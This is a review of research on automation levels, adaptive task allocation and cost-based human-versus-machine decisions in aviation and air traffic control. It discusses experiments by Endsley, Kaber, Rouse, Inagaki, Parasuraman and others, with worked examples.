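In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested all ten levels of their own scale. Kaber and Endsley's 1997 paper reports the same experiment with more detail on individual levels. Thirty university students watched boxes of various colours and sizes move towards the centre of a screen at different speeds. They received rewards for eliminating boxes and penalties for any that reached a deadline in the middle. There were too many boxes to eliminate them all, so the students needed a strategy.

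Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them the automation failed three times, and the student had to work by hand for a minute each time. In the other two, the experimenters froze the simulation three times to measure situation awareness with SAGAT.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Boxes dealt with | Best at levels 2 and 3 |
| Boxes that reached the deadline | Fewest at levels 7 and 8, most under manual control |
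| Taking over after a failure | Worst at levels 3 and 8 |
| Understanding of the situation | Best at levels 6, 8, 9 and 10 |

No level did well on everything. Students using batch processing (level 3) processed more boxes than almost anyone else but were among the worst at taking over. Kaber and Endsley suggest that people who queue their choices in advance think about future boxes and stop paying attention to the present one. Students using automated decision making (level 8) let few boxes through and understood the situation well, but they also took over badly.

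Endsley and Kaber found that people gained most when the computer implemented their choices, as long as it kept working. When it failed, people who had not been implementing anything recovered worse. Sharing the job of generating options made performance worse than leaving it entirely to the person or entirely to the computer, which counts against the view that keeping both parties involved is good in itself. When both produce options, someone has to compare them, and with boxes arriving all the time, the comparison may hurt performance more than the extra options help.

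The result for situation awareness nearly contradicts the navigation experiment. Students understood the boxes better and had a lower workload when the computer did some or all of the selecting, and full automation was among the best conditions. Kaber and Endsley attribute this to choosing, which took up time the students needed for looking.

Both explanations could be true, because people might stop thinking about the system when they have too little to do and have no time to look at it when they have too much. If so, automation would improve awareness in a hectic task and reduce it in a calm one. The two experiments also differed in other ways, so this is only a plausible reading of them.

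The failures in the box experiment were also unusually easy for the students to handle. With three one-minute failures in every ten minutes, they spent almost a third of those trials working by hand and could expect the next failure. A controller whose computer fails once in five years has neither recent practice nor reason to expect a failure. The results for individual levels are also uncertain, because thirty students with two failure trials each provide only six such trials per level if spread evenly over ten levels.

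### A robot for nuclear material

Kaber, Onal and Endsley returned to remote control in an experiment published in 2000. Participants used five levels of automation to operate a simulated telerobot (a remotely controlled robot) that handled nuclear material. The researchers measured performance, situation awareness and workload, and they again made the automation fail. Because nuclear material is dangerous, the operator works at a distance, much as in the task that had produced the original scale.

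The table compares the three experiments using Kendall's rank correlation, which shows how consistently each measure improves or worsens from the least to the most automated condition within an experiment. A value of 1 would mean that the measure improved with every increase in automation, −1 that it worsened with every increase, and 0 that it had no overall trend.

| Experiment | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
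|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation (1995) | No figure | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Boxes (1999) | 0.64 | 0.03 | 0.60 |
| Telerobot (2000) | 0.32 | −0.41 | −0.63 |

When the telerobot was more automated, routine performance was slightly better and workload was clearly lower, but situation awareness and performance after a failure were worse. More automation also went with worse situation awareness in the navigation task, but not in the task with the boxes.

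These correlations would not reveal a peak in the middle. If performance rose up to level 5 and then fell by the same amount, the correlation would be close to 0. In the box experiment, the correlation for taking over was 0.03, even though performance was bad at levels 3 and 8 but not at some neighbouring levels. Those results show two dips, though, whereas a best level in the middle of the scale would appear as a peak.

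### Whether the middle is best

Only the box experiment found that intermediate levels beat both ends of the scale on the same measure. This happened on two measures, but levels 2 and 3 were best on one and levels 7 and 8 on the other. Kaber and Endsley count levels 2 through 8 as intermediate. A claim that the best level on a ten-step scale lies somewhere in that range is hard to disprove, and a designer who accepts it still has seven levels to choose from.

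Compromise is a more promising argument for the middle levels, but a trade-off alone does not make them best. If automation improves routine performance and harms recovery, as it did with the telerobot, a designer who cares about both might settle halfway. But suppose each extra level adds 5 points to a score for routine performance and takes 8 points off a score for handling failures. Then no weighting of the two scores makes level 5 better than both ends of the scale. With equal weights, each extra level lowers the combined score by 1.5 points, so the designer should choose manual control. With 90 per cent of the weight on routine performance, each level raises it by 3.7 points, so the designer should choose full automation.

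An intermediate level of automation can be best only if the routine benefit and the harm to recovery don't both rise in straight lines. The first few levels may bring most of the benefit, or the harm may stay small until the person stops choosing actions and then grow quickly. Both are plausible, but these experiments, with five or ten conditions and small groups of students, could not measure the curves precisely enough to tell. In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments, including these three, and looked for a point at which the harm begins.

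The box experiment is also a reason to doubt that even a single job has one best level. If automation helps an overloaded person keep track of things but makes an underloaded person lose track, the best level for an air traffic controller will depend on the traffic. A sector with four aircraft at dawn might have twenty by nine o'clock. A designer who has to pick one level for the whole shift will get it wrong for part of the day.

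## From 1977: reassigning tasks while the work goes on

The division of work can change during a shift. William Rouse, an engineer at the University of Illinois, began exploring this idea in the mid-1970s during an Air Force project on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. The project team found that the pilot and the computer sometimes each chose a reasonable action, but the two actions conflicted. The Fitts list, which gives each task to the better performer, was little help because either the pilot or the computer could do many of these tasks well enough. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, quotes Rouse's later account of the insight: "Why should function, tasks, etc. be strictly allocated to only one performer?"

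Airline pilots already work this way. They usually control both course and height during take-off, may hand height over to the automation in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one back for the descent. Inagaki points out that a designer who had to assign each function permanently would have only four options, and none would be practical for a whole flight.

### A waiting line with two servers

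In *Human-Computer Interaction in Multitask Situations*, Rouse (1977) proposed that people and computers should have overlapping responsibilities, and modeled this arrangement with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines. The "customers" in his model are events that need attention, such as a warning light or two converging aircraft, and the "servers" that handle them are the person and the computer. Rouse ran simulations that varied how often events arrived, how much the person and the computer differed in speed, how often each made mistakes, and how much feedback passed between them.

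The simplest version has one server. Suppose a person can handle 8 tasks an hour and receives 6. If tasks arrive at random and the time each one takes also varies randomly, the mean time from a task's arrival to its completion is

1 ÷ (tasks the person can handle per hour − tasks that arrive per hour) = 1 ÷ (8 − 6) = 0.5 hours, or 30 minutes.

The work takes only 7.5 of those minutes, and the task spends the other 22.5 waiting. If a machine takes over 2 tasks an hour, the person's remaining tasks take 1 ÷ (8 − 4) hours, or 15 minutes, of which 7.5 are waiting. Moving a third of the tasks cuts the wait by two-thirds. Random arrivals tend to bunch, and a person who is busy three-quarters of the time has little spare time to clear the backlog.

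That is still a fixed division. Suppose instead that the computer works as fast as the person but helps only while at least three tasks are waiting or in progress.

| Arrangement | Tasks per hour done by the person | Tasks per hour done by the computer | Mean time to complete a task (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 6 | 0 | 30 |
| Computer always takes a third of the tasks | 4 | 2 | 13 |
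| Computer helps only with a backlog | 5 | 1 | 12 |

Under the third arrangement, the computer does half as much work as under the fixed division, yet the average task is finished slightly sooner. The person does more of the work and so gets more practice.

These figures depend on generous assumptions. Tasks arrive at a steady average rate, all of them can wait, and the person works equally fast whether tired, bored or rushed. The computer drops an unfinished task as soon as the backlog clears, and the person picks it up without losing any time. In reality, the person has to find out what the computer has already done. Suppose keeping track of the computer under the fixed division lengthens each of the person's tasks from 7.5 minutes to 10. The person can then handle only 6 an hour, and with 4 arriving, the mean time is 1 ÷ (6 − 4) hours, or 30 minutes again, which cancels the whole benefit.

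### Eight students and a computer copilot

Mathematicians had already studied when to switch a server on and off, and Rouse, Chu and colleagues (1976) reviewed their results in *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*. For several kinds of queue, the optimal policy is to start the server when the line grows past a certain length and stop it when the line shrinks to a second, lower length. The gap between the two lengths prevents constant switching, which matters if every switch carries a penalty.

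Chu and Rouse, in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*, built a computer copilot that followed this kind of policy. Eight engineering students flew a simulated Boeing 707 along a route while watching six dials for systems such as the engines and fuel. When a pointer dropped, the student had to work through a checklist on a keyboard. In some runs the computer counted the events waiting and began to help when there were too many. Before dealing with an event, it flashed a label for four seconds so that the student could take the event first. It stopped helping when no events were waiting. The table gives the mean time in seconds from the start of an event to its completion.

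| Who flew | How often events arrived | Without the computer's help | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | Less often | 9.7 | 9.8 |
| Autopilot | More often | 15.8 | 13.2 |
| Student | Less often | 23.6 | 17.2 |
| Student | More often | 27.8 | 19.2 |

The computer made no real difference in the easiest condition and saved almost nine seconds per event in the hardest. In another set of runs, the autopilot sometimes failed and the student had to fly by hand. Chu and Rouse lowered the computer's starting threshold from 3 to 1 during these periods. When events were frequent, this reduced the mean delay from 15.5 seconds to 13.3. The students also rated the work as less effort when the computer helped, but they didn't fly more accurately.

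The queueing model predicted most of the delays fairly well. Its largest miss was for students flying by hand without help when events were frequent, where it predicted a delay of 32.9 seconds and the measured delay was 27.8. In their journal paper on the research, *Adaptive Allocation of Decisionmaking Responsibility between Human and Computer in Multitask Situations*, Chu and Rouse (1979) added that the share of time a person was busy correlated highly with the effort the person reported. A designer could therefore use such a model to estimate workload before building anything.

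The experiment is weaker evidence for switching the computer off again. Chu and Rouse programmed the computer to make no mistakes, and they acknowledged that leaving it on all the time is the best policy if running and switching it cost almost nothing. They limited its use because they thought that the person would often be better at the task and that people need some work to stay alert. But the experiment had no condition in which the computer was always on, so the results cannot show whether limiting its use did any good.

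### When the computer should step in

A count of waiting events is only one possible trigger for reassigning tasks. Inagaki, an engineer at the University of Tsukuba, groups the alternatives into critical events, measurements of the operator's performance or body, and models of the operator.

| Trigger | When the computer would take over some of the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A thunderstorm closes a busy route | The same event may overload one controller and not another |
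| Measured performance | The controller starts answering radio calls late | The controller is already struggling by then |
| Physiological signals | The controller's pupils widen or heart rate changes | The signals are noisy, and some people dislike being monitored |
| Operator model | A program predicts from flight plans that the controller will soon have too much to do | Accurate models of people are hard to build |

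Events are the easiest trigger for reassigning tasks, since nobody has to work out what the operator is thinking. The US Navy's Aegis combat system, for example, has a small set of rules for its modes. In one mode, the crew controls everything. In another, the system prepares a weapon but a person must press the fire button. In the fastest, the system defends the ship without waiting for the crew, who may not have time to react.

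Physiological signals are continuous, which makes them useful for monitoring supervisors who rarely press a button, but turning them into reliable decisions is still difficult. For a US Army experiment (report dated November 2025), Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, used an operator model instead because they considered this step infeasible with current technology. They calculated a workload score for each of 192 combinations of subtasks, and their system used these scores to estimate the pilot's workload over the previous ten seconds and the next five.

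These triggers depend on the state of the person or the surroundings, whereas deferral in machine learning depends mainly on how uncertain the computer's own answer is.

### Which part of the job to switch

Designers who change the division of work over time still have to choose which level of automation to use. In a 1997 study, *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, David Kaber combined different levels with fixed schedules of manual and automatic control. Low to intermediate automation gave better performance and situation awareness than fully manual or fully automatic control. The schedule mainly affected workload, which people rated lower when the automatic periods were longer.

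Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, also combined levels of automation with cycles of manual and automatic control. People had better situation awareness when the computer helped with decisions than when it helped with monitoring or carrying out actions. Similarly, students in the earlier experiment with boxes understood the situation better when the computer did some of the selecting.

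In Kaber's 1997 study, several functions switched together, so it was impossible to tell which one mattered. Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, separated them in a NASA-funded experiment. Forty students cleared simulated aircraft for landing, which took two steps for each aircraft. They could see only a small part of the radar screen at a time and had to move this window around to find the traffic. Four groups of eight each had automation for one of the four stages in Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's model, and a fifth group always worked by hand:

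- **Gathering information:** the computer moved the window around the screen.
- **Analysing it:** a table listed every aircraft with its speed, direction and any possible collision.
- **Choosing an action:** a table ranked the aircraft by urgency.
- **Carrying it out:** the student clicked once on an aircraft, and the computer completed the second step.

The students also had to keep a moving pointer within a safe range on a second screen. When a student's score on this secondary task fell well below their training average, an experimenter secretly switched on the automation. When the score rose well above that average, the experimenter switched the automation off, and the students weren't warned either time.

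Automating the last stage appeared to work best. While the automation was on, the group with that stage automated cleared the largest share of aircraft, although the difference between groups was marginally significant. In the second of two trials, this group also did significantly better during its manual periods than the students who always worked by hand.

Students given the table of flight information did worse on the secondary task when the automation was on, probably because they spent time reading the table. The automation was meant to relieve overloaded students, but this aid gave them more to look at. It was also slow to switch off, since a student's score had to recover first.

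The comparison with manual work favours adaptive automation more than it should. In the adaptive groups, the computer tended to help when a student was overloaded, so their manual periods left out many of the hardest minutes, which the always-manual group's average included. The conditions also differed in difficulty, because two of the adaptive groups had five aircraft on the screen at a time and the other two had six. No group had the same automation switched on permanently.

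Hilburn and others did make this comparison in an experiment published in 1997. According to Kaber and colleagues, experienced controllers handled airport arrivals with a computer adviser that was always off, always on, or on only in heavy traffic. Mental workload rose least when the adviser was on only in heavy traffic. This is better evidence that the timing of help matters, at least for workload.

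### Who decides when to switch

Many designers hold that a person must always have final authority over automation. This rules out level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the computer acts unless somebody vetoes it, and every level above it. Rouse saw a difficulty with this principle, because people have the least attention to spare for requesting help when they most need it, and those with time to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it.

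The experiments that Inagaki reviews had mixed results on whether people should decide when to automate a task. In one, people managed resources more efficiently if they chose for themselves when to automate a tracking task. In another, leaving the choice to people was less beneficial when workload could rise suddenly. In a third, tired people were less likely to turn the automation on, even when they were supposed to.

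Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, used probability to argue that the machine should sometimes take control. Suppose the car ahead brakes hard and the driver does not react. The computer can sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Either way, it first has to recognise the danger and notice that the driver isn't braking. The chances of avoiding a crash are

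- **with a warning:** chance of recognising the danger × chance of noticing that the driver isn't braking × chance that the driver responds in time
- **with automatic braking:** chance of recognising the danger × chance of noticing that the driver isn't braking.

If these chances are 95, 98 and 80 per cent, a warning prevents about 74 per cent of crashes and automatic braking prevents about 93 per cent. Automatic braking can never do worse than a warning by this measure, because it removes one of the things that can go wrong.

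But the computer will also sometimes give false alarms. Inagaki and Sheridan show that these are equally likely with either design, but a needless warning is only annoying, while needless braking could cause a rear-end collision. Suppose that in every 100,000 checks there are ten real emergencies in which the driver does nothing, and that the computer wrongly classifies one safe situation in a thousand as dangerous. Automatic braking then prevents about two more crashes than a warning would, but causes 98 needless emergency stops. It is worth having only if fewer than about one in fifty of those stops causes an equally bad crash. The argument for machine authority therefore depends heavily on a low rate of false alarms.

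People also object to some uses of this authority more than others. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan describe, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but were less willing to accept a system that stopped them from changing lanes into the path of a faster car, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning and never made a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine step in when they have failed to act, but don't want it to stop them from doing something they are attempting. One compromise is to make the steering wheel stiffer but still let a determined driver turn it.

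The argument is strongest when there is very little time. When an engine fails on the runway, a pilot has one or two seconds to notice and understand the problem, decide whether to stop, and begin stopping. The argument is much weaker for the two converging airliners, where the computer has time to ask the controller first.

### Asking the pilot first

In the US Army experiment, Vogl and colleagues had 24 military aviators, with an average of about 2,600 flight hours, perform four cockpit-like tasks at once. They compared two responses when the operator model indicated too much or too little work. The system either suggested switching a task or switched it without asking, and the aviators could not reverse a forced switch. The automation was imperfect by design, with a target score of 80 or 85 per cent depending on the task.

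Aviators understood the situation much better when they had the choice. On questions about what was going on, their average scores were 0.85 and 0.82 out of 1 with voluntary switches, and 0.70 and 0.57 with forced ones. But one question was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people remember that more easily if they made the decision themselves. Voluntary switching also led to better-judged reliance on the automation. This doesn't contradict Inagaki and Sheridan, whose argument is about emergencies when there is no time to ask.

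Vogl and colleagues also varied whether a panel showed the estimated workload and the thresholds for switching. They conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend leaving it out by default. Their published averages do not support this very well. The aviators rated their workload between 60 and 62 out of 100 in all four conditions, and their multitasking efficiency was higher with the panel (0.76 and 0.83) than without it (0.62 and 0.64). Vogl and colleagues also report that people predicted what would happen next better without the panel, but the average scores were higher with it (0.72 and 0.54) than without it (0.21 and 0.36). Their advice to let pilots choose has better support than their advice to leave the panel out.

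### How long a switch has to last

Asking, explaining and taking over all use up attention. Suppose a computer saves an air traffic controller 20 seconds of work in every minute, but handing over the aircraft and later taking them back takes the controller 90 seconds. The controller saves time overall only if the computer keeps the work for more than four and a half minutes. In a busy spell of three minutes, using the computer would lose the controller 30 seconds.

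Controllers take back control less often when automatic periods are long, which might be one reason why people in Kaber's 1997 study found long periods less demanding. However, long periods also give the controller more time to lose track of the traffic, so taking back control may require more effort after a longer period. To choose the best length, a designer would need to know how quickly that effort grows, which probably differs between a task with six dials and a sector with twenty aircraft.

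Unlike a system that breaks, adaptive automation can return the work when traffic is light and give the controller a few minutes' notice to rebuild a picture of the sector. Regular handbacks would also provide the manual practice that Bainbridge recommended in every shift. They would prepare the controller less well for a computer failure during a busy period, when an adaptive system is likely to be doing the largest share of the work.

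## 2000: four stages of automation and an expected-value test

The ten-step scale leaves out the alerting design's main contribution, finding the conflict. In the four-stage model that Parasuraman and colleagues published in 2000, a system has a separate level of automation for each stage instead of a single number.

The model grew out of a simpler one in the 1998 National Research Council report on air traffic control, which Wickens and Parasuraman helped to edit. The report used one scale for gathering and integrating information, one for choosing an action, and one for carrying it out. The third scale had only two settings, manual and automatic. The 2000 model separates gathering information from analysing it, and all four of its scales run from fully manual to fully automatic.

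### What each stage covers

Gathering information includes sorting it as well as sensing it. At a low level of automation, a radar screen shows every aircraft in the same way. At a higher level, the computer highlights some aircraft, and at a higher level still it hides the others, so the controller cannot notice anything the computer has left out. In Inagaki's cockpit example, sensors detect an engine fire during take-off, but the system may delay the fire bell until the aircraft has climbed to about 400 feet, while the pilots are busiest.

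Analysing information means working out what it implies, often by prediction. For example, a computer can calculate how long until two aircraft meet from their positions, headings and speeds. The National Research Council considers the analysis more automated if the computer also turns this time into a priority score or gives a confidence level for the result.

The ten-step scale describes choosing an action better than it describes the other stages. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, for example, tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Pilots should start the manoeuvre within five seconds, but they may disregard the advice if they are sure it is wrong. Inagaki therefore puts the system at level 4.

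Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens used a photocopier to illustrate levels of automation in carrying out an action. It can leave the sorting and stapling to the user, do the sorting, or do both. Aviation has mostly kept automation low at this stage, and Inagaki doubts that this is always wise. In 1995, the pilots of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground-proximity warning but did not retract the speed brake they had extended earlier, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction of the brake could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting full thrust and the speed brake together.

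The stages overlap. To highlight two aircraft that are going to conflict, a computer must first calculate that they will, so this kind of highlighting belongs to both of the first two stages. *Final Report and Recommendations for Research on Human-Automation Interaction* (Sheridan, Corker and Nadler, 2006), a study of future air traffic for NASA, divides automation into slightly different stages: sensing, display, decision aiding and control.

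### Two profiles for the converging aircraft

The table compares the alerting design with a new one, the drafting design. In the drafting design, the controller spots the two aircraft without help and marks them on the screen. The computer then offers two or three safe manoeuvres and sends the one the controller picks.

| Stage | Alerting design | Drafting design |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | High: the computer picks out the two aircraft | Low: the screen shows all aircraft alike |
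| Analysing it | High: the computer predicts how close they will pass | Low: the controller judges this by eye |
| Choosing an action | Level 1: the controller thinks of a manoeuvre | Level 3: the computer narrows the choice to two or three |
| Carrying it out | Low: the controller speaks to the pilot | High: the computer sends the instruction |

On the single scale, the drafting design ranks higher, although its computer does nothing until the controller has found the problem. The profiles show where each design is vulnerable. If the alerting design's computer fails without warning, the controller may never learn about the conflict, whereas if the drafting design's computer fails, the controller already knows about the conflict and has to think of a manoeuvre and use the radio. The profiles do not show which design has more automation overall, and there may be no good answer to that.

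The proposing design has the same profile as the alerting design, except that the choice of action is at level 4. The controlling design raises the choice to level 7 and also automates the last stage.

Ten levels at each of four stages would allow 10,000 profiles. A designer cannot rank these profiles by averaging their levels, because the levels are only qualitative and relative, as the National Research Council had warned in 1998.

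### The procedure, step by step

Parasuraman and colleagues propose a procedure for choosing among these profiles:

1. Take one stage and choose a trial level for it.
2. Consider what this level would do to the person's workload, situation awareness and skill, and whether it would make the person complacent, meaning too ready to trust the automation without checking. If the effects are bad, change the level and repeat this step.
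3. Consider how reliable the automation is and what its mistakes would cost, and change the level again if necessary.
4. Do the same for the other stages.

They call the effects on people the primary criteria, and reliability and the cost of errors secondary ones. But the effects on people can depend on reliability. A computer that reduces a controller's workload when it is nearly always right may increase that workload when it is often wrong, because the controller has to check everything. A designer who learns something new about reliability in step 3 may therefore have to go back to step 2.

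Suppose a designer is deciding how far to automate the choice of manoeuvre and starts at level 6, where an announced descent goes ahead unless the controller objects. This would reduce the workload in a busy sector. But a controller who rarely objects may stop reading the announcements, lose track of which aircraft have changed height, and get out of practice at resolving conflicts. So the designer tries level 4, where the controller has to act on each recommendation. The secondary criteria also favour level 4, because the computer may have no data showing that a pilot is short of fuel, and a bad instruction could cause a collision.

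The same procedure gives a different answer for passing an aircraft to the controller of the next sector. The National Research Council treats this as a decision with predictable consequences and little risk. The outcome of an instruction to a pilot is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may carry it out wrongly. A designer could reasonably let the computer hand over aircraft by itself but not instruct pilots to descend.

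Step 2 requires evidence about people, and the experiments available in 2000 gave conflicting results on situation awareness. A designer could cite the box experiment in favour of more automation or the navigation experiment against it. From 2014, researchers also examined whether the harm begins when automation moves from analysing information to choosing actions.

### Recommendations for air traffic control

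Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens built on the National Research Council's recommendations for air traffic control. The council's panel wanted reliable, high-level automation for gathering, integrating and presenting information. It also recommended high levels of automation for decisions with little uncertainty or risk. For riskier decisions, the computer should go no further than suggesting one action (level 4).

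The panel allowed for levels above this limit if the design prevented loss of vigilance, situation awareness, skill and teamwork. The design would also have to counteract complacency, let people recover from a failure, and provide a way to resolve conflicts if aircraft came too close.

The panel's advice on the last stage depends on the level chosen for the stage before it. When the computer recommends a single manoeuvre, the panel wanted the controller to speak or enter the instruction rather than approve it with one click, because the few seconds of extra work encourage the controller to review it. For similar reasons, the panel said that instructions sent to the cockpit by data link should load into the aircraft's flight computer only when the pilot chooses to load them.

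This advice is a good reason to look at the whole profile. If repeating the instruction makes the controller think about it, automating the sending of messages could let more bad manoeuvres through. The simple form of the procedure could easily miss this because it takes the stages one at a time, and automating that step looks like an obvious improvement on its own, since computers send messages quickly and accurately.

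The procedure narrows the choice but does not identify the best design. It gives no way to weigh a small loss of skill against a large reduction in workload, and no rule for when to stop revising, so two competent teams could follow every step and end up with different designs. Parasuraman and colleagues provide a sensible list of things to check, but they overstate their model when they call it an "objective basis", because much of the answer still depends on the designer's judgement.

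Inagaki makes a similar complaint about discussions of whether the person or the computer should have authority, and argues that settling the question requires mathematical models, simulations and experiments. Parasuraman's *Designing automation for human use* (2000) reviewed quantitative models alongside the four-stage model.

### Pricing misses and false alarms

Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a calculation for one narrow question: whether a person or a machine should be responsible for detecting a failure. A failure here could be a broken pump or two aircraft on course to pass too close. Either the person or the machine can miss a real failure or raise a false alarm, and each kind of mistake has a cost. If p is the chance that a failure is present at any one check, then

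expected cost = p × miss rate × miss cost + (1 − p) × false-alarm rate × false-alarm cost.

The designer works this out for the person and for the machine and chooses whichever has the lower figure. Both costs are measured against the right decision. The cost of a false alarm, for instance, is how much worse a needless descent is than leaving the aircraft alone.

Take an invented case in which one check in a hundred involves a real conflict and a false alarm costs 5 units. The person misses 10 per cent of conflicts and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of safe cases. The machine misses only 2 per cent but raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe cases. If a miss costs M units, the expected costs per check are

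- **person:** 0.01 × 0.10 × M + 0.99 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.001M + 0.2475
- **machine:** 0.01 × 0.02 × M + 0.99 × 0.10 × 5 = 0.0002M + 0.495.

These are equal when M is about 309. Below that the person is cheaper, and above it the machine is.

In 10,000 checks there are 100 real conflicts, of which the person misses ten and the machine misses two. The machine also raises 990 false alarms, compared with the person's 495. Choosing the machine therefore avoids eight misses but adds 495 false alarms, which carry a total penalty of 2,475 units, or about 309 for each miss avoided. The machine is the better choice if missing one conflict is worse than ordering about 62 needless manoeuvres.

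This improves on the Fitts list, which gives the job to whichever does it better. In this example neither does it better, since the machine misses less and the person raises fewer false alarms. The calculation therefore requires the designer to judge how bad each kind of mistake is, which is unnecessary only if one of the two makes fewer mistakes of both kinds.

Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria that a designer could use instead of minimising expected cost. One common alternative is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. This would not help here, because the worst outcome is a missed conflict whether a person or a machine is watching.

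### Why rare failures make the answer fragile

The break-even point depends heavily on how common failures are. The next table keeps everything else in the example the same.

| How often a check involves a real failure | Miss cost above which the machine is cheaper |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 28 |
| 1 in 100 | 309 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,122 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 31,247 |

When failures are rarer, there are fewer misses to avoid and slightly more false alarms. A designer who doesn't know whether failures occur once in a thousand checks or once in ten thousand could misjudge the break-even point by about a factor of ten.

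Such uncertainty is normal for rare events. The National Research Council advises extreme caution with reliability figures such as 0.997, because for probabilities close to 0 or 1 the uncertainty tends to be very large compared with the estimate. Analysts also cannot include causes they have not thought of. The council gives the example of a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control centre with a digger.

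The error rates are also hard to measure. Suppose the machine misses one of 50 real conflicts in a test, the 2 per cent in the example. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its true miss rate runs from below 0.1 per cent to a little over 10 per cent, so the machine might be no better than the person. If the true rate is 9 per cent, the break-even point rises from 309 to 2,475. Even a test this small would take about 5,000 ordinary checks, because only one in a hundred involves a conflict.

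A tester could save time by making conflicts more common, but that might change how people behave. The National Research Council says controllers are bad at noticing unexpected, infrequent events. Someone who sees a conflict every few minutes in a simulator is probably less likely to miss one than someone who sees one a month, so the test would overstate how well they will do at work. The council's panel asked for research on how to apply results to real work when they come from simulations in which participants know that a rare event could happen.

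Frequent false alarms can also change how people respond. The FAA chapter warns that when few alarms are real, people tend to ignore them, mistrust them or turn them off. In the example, only about 9 per cent of the machine's alarms are real. If the controller starts ignoring them, the machine's 2 per cent miss rate no longer describes how often the controller and machine together miss a danger.

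### Adjusting the threshold

The calculation also treats the machine's error rates as fixed, although a designer can usually change them by adjusting the threshold at which the machine raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and more misses. Signal detection theory, which uses expected values in much the same way, separates this threshold from the ability to tell failures from safe cases. It measures that ability with d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), the distance between the average evidence in the two kinds of case, in standard deviations.

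Under the usual assumption that the evidence follows a bell curve with the same spread in both kinds of case, d′ is about 2.9 for the person and 3.3 for the machine, so the machine is better at telling the two kinds apart. With a miss cost of 309, the machine's best threshold would produce about 6 per cent misses and 3.5 per cent false alarms, and its expected cost would fall by a third, from 0.56 to 0.37. The person's threshold is already close to the best for these costs, so adjusting it would gain almost nothing. The tie at 309 therefore depends on the machine's threshold being badly set, and a designer should adjust it before comparing the two.

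### When both are watching

The basic comparison assumes that either the person or the machine does the job alone, but often both could watch. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that their method can also compare modes of automation. If the person and the machine make mistakes independently, multiplying their error rates gives the probability that both are wrong. The table applies this to the original example.

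| Who has to raise the alarm | Misses (%) | False alarms (%) | Cheapest option when a miss costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both person and machine | 11.8 | 0.5 | Less than about 480 |
| Machine alone | 2 | 10 | About 480 to 1,240 |
| Either one | 0.2 | 14.5 | More than about 1,240 |
| Person alone | 10 | 5 | Never |

Relying on the person alone never has the lowest cost. At a miss cost of 309, where the person and the machine tied in the original comparison, acting only when both agree has a cost about 30 per cent lower than relying on either alone, so a designer who considered only the two original options would overlook the best one.

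But the table assumes that the controller and the computer make mistakes independently, and a faulty radar signal could mislead both. In the worst case, the controller misses every conflict that the computer misses. Acting on either alarm would then still leave 2 per cent of conflicts undetected, ten times as many as the table shows and the same share as the computer alone. Separate error rates don't show how much the mistakes overlap, so a tester would have to record what both did in the same cases.

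The person's judgments also stop being independent of the machine's when the person can see its answer. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) describes how a rational person would use that answer. In the example, the chance of a conflict is 1 per cent before the machine responds. By Bayes' rule, it rises to about 9 per cent after an alarm and falls to about 1 in 4,500 if there is none. The person should therefore act on weaker evidence after an alarm and require much stronger evidence without one. This makes the person more likely to miss the same conflicts as the machine.

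The model also limits how well the pair can do. Their combined d′ is at least the person's own and at most

√(person's d′² + machine's d′²).

With 2.9 for the person and 3.3 for the machine, the maximum for the two together is about 4.4, much better than either alone. The minimum is 2.9, which is worse than the machine alone. So even a person who uses the machine's answer well is not guaranteed to achieve complementarity, and one who ignores it or follows it blindly is less likely to.

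Sheridan and Parasuraman's method is most useful when failures are fairly common, the costs are roughly known and one performer works alone. For mid-air conflicts, a designer can at least use the calculation to find which uncertain number matters most. The method covers only the detection of a failure, so choosing among several manoeuvres, or estimating how much skill controllers will lose over ten years, would require a different model.

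### The model in official guidance

The FAA's 2003 design standard cites the four-stage model and reproduces the ten-level scale. Its separate sections on information automation, decision aids and control automation are closer to the three scales of 1998 than to the four stages of 2000.

The FAA standard's limit on automating risky decisions comes from a National Research Council panel, but the standard omits the panel's conditions for using higher levels of automation. The limit is a "should" rule, whereas "shall" rules in the same chapter forbid systems so dependent on automation that people can no longer recover from an emergency.

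Other advice in the chapter fits less well with a four-part profile. Under one rule, designers should automate a practised sequence of actions completely or not at all, because partial automation brings no advantage and may make performance worse. If experienced controllers resolve a conflict and give the instruction as a single habit, the four-stage model would allow a designer to automate one step without the other, but doing so would break this rule. The chapter also recommends comparing manual, partly automated, fully automated and adaptive versions in realistic simulations, which would be a better way to settle such a case than the model or the rule, though more expensive.

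The nuclear industry adapted the idea more freely. *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems* (O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues, 2010) describes guidance that Brookhaven National Laboratory and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed for safety reviews of power plants. It cites the 2000 model as one way to divide up what automation does, but uses a list already used in earlier nuclear guidance.

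| Function in the nuclear guidance | Example of automation | Closest stage in the 2000 model |
|---|---|---|
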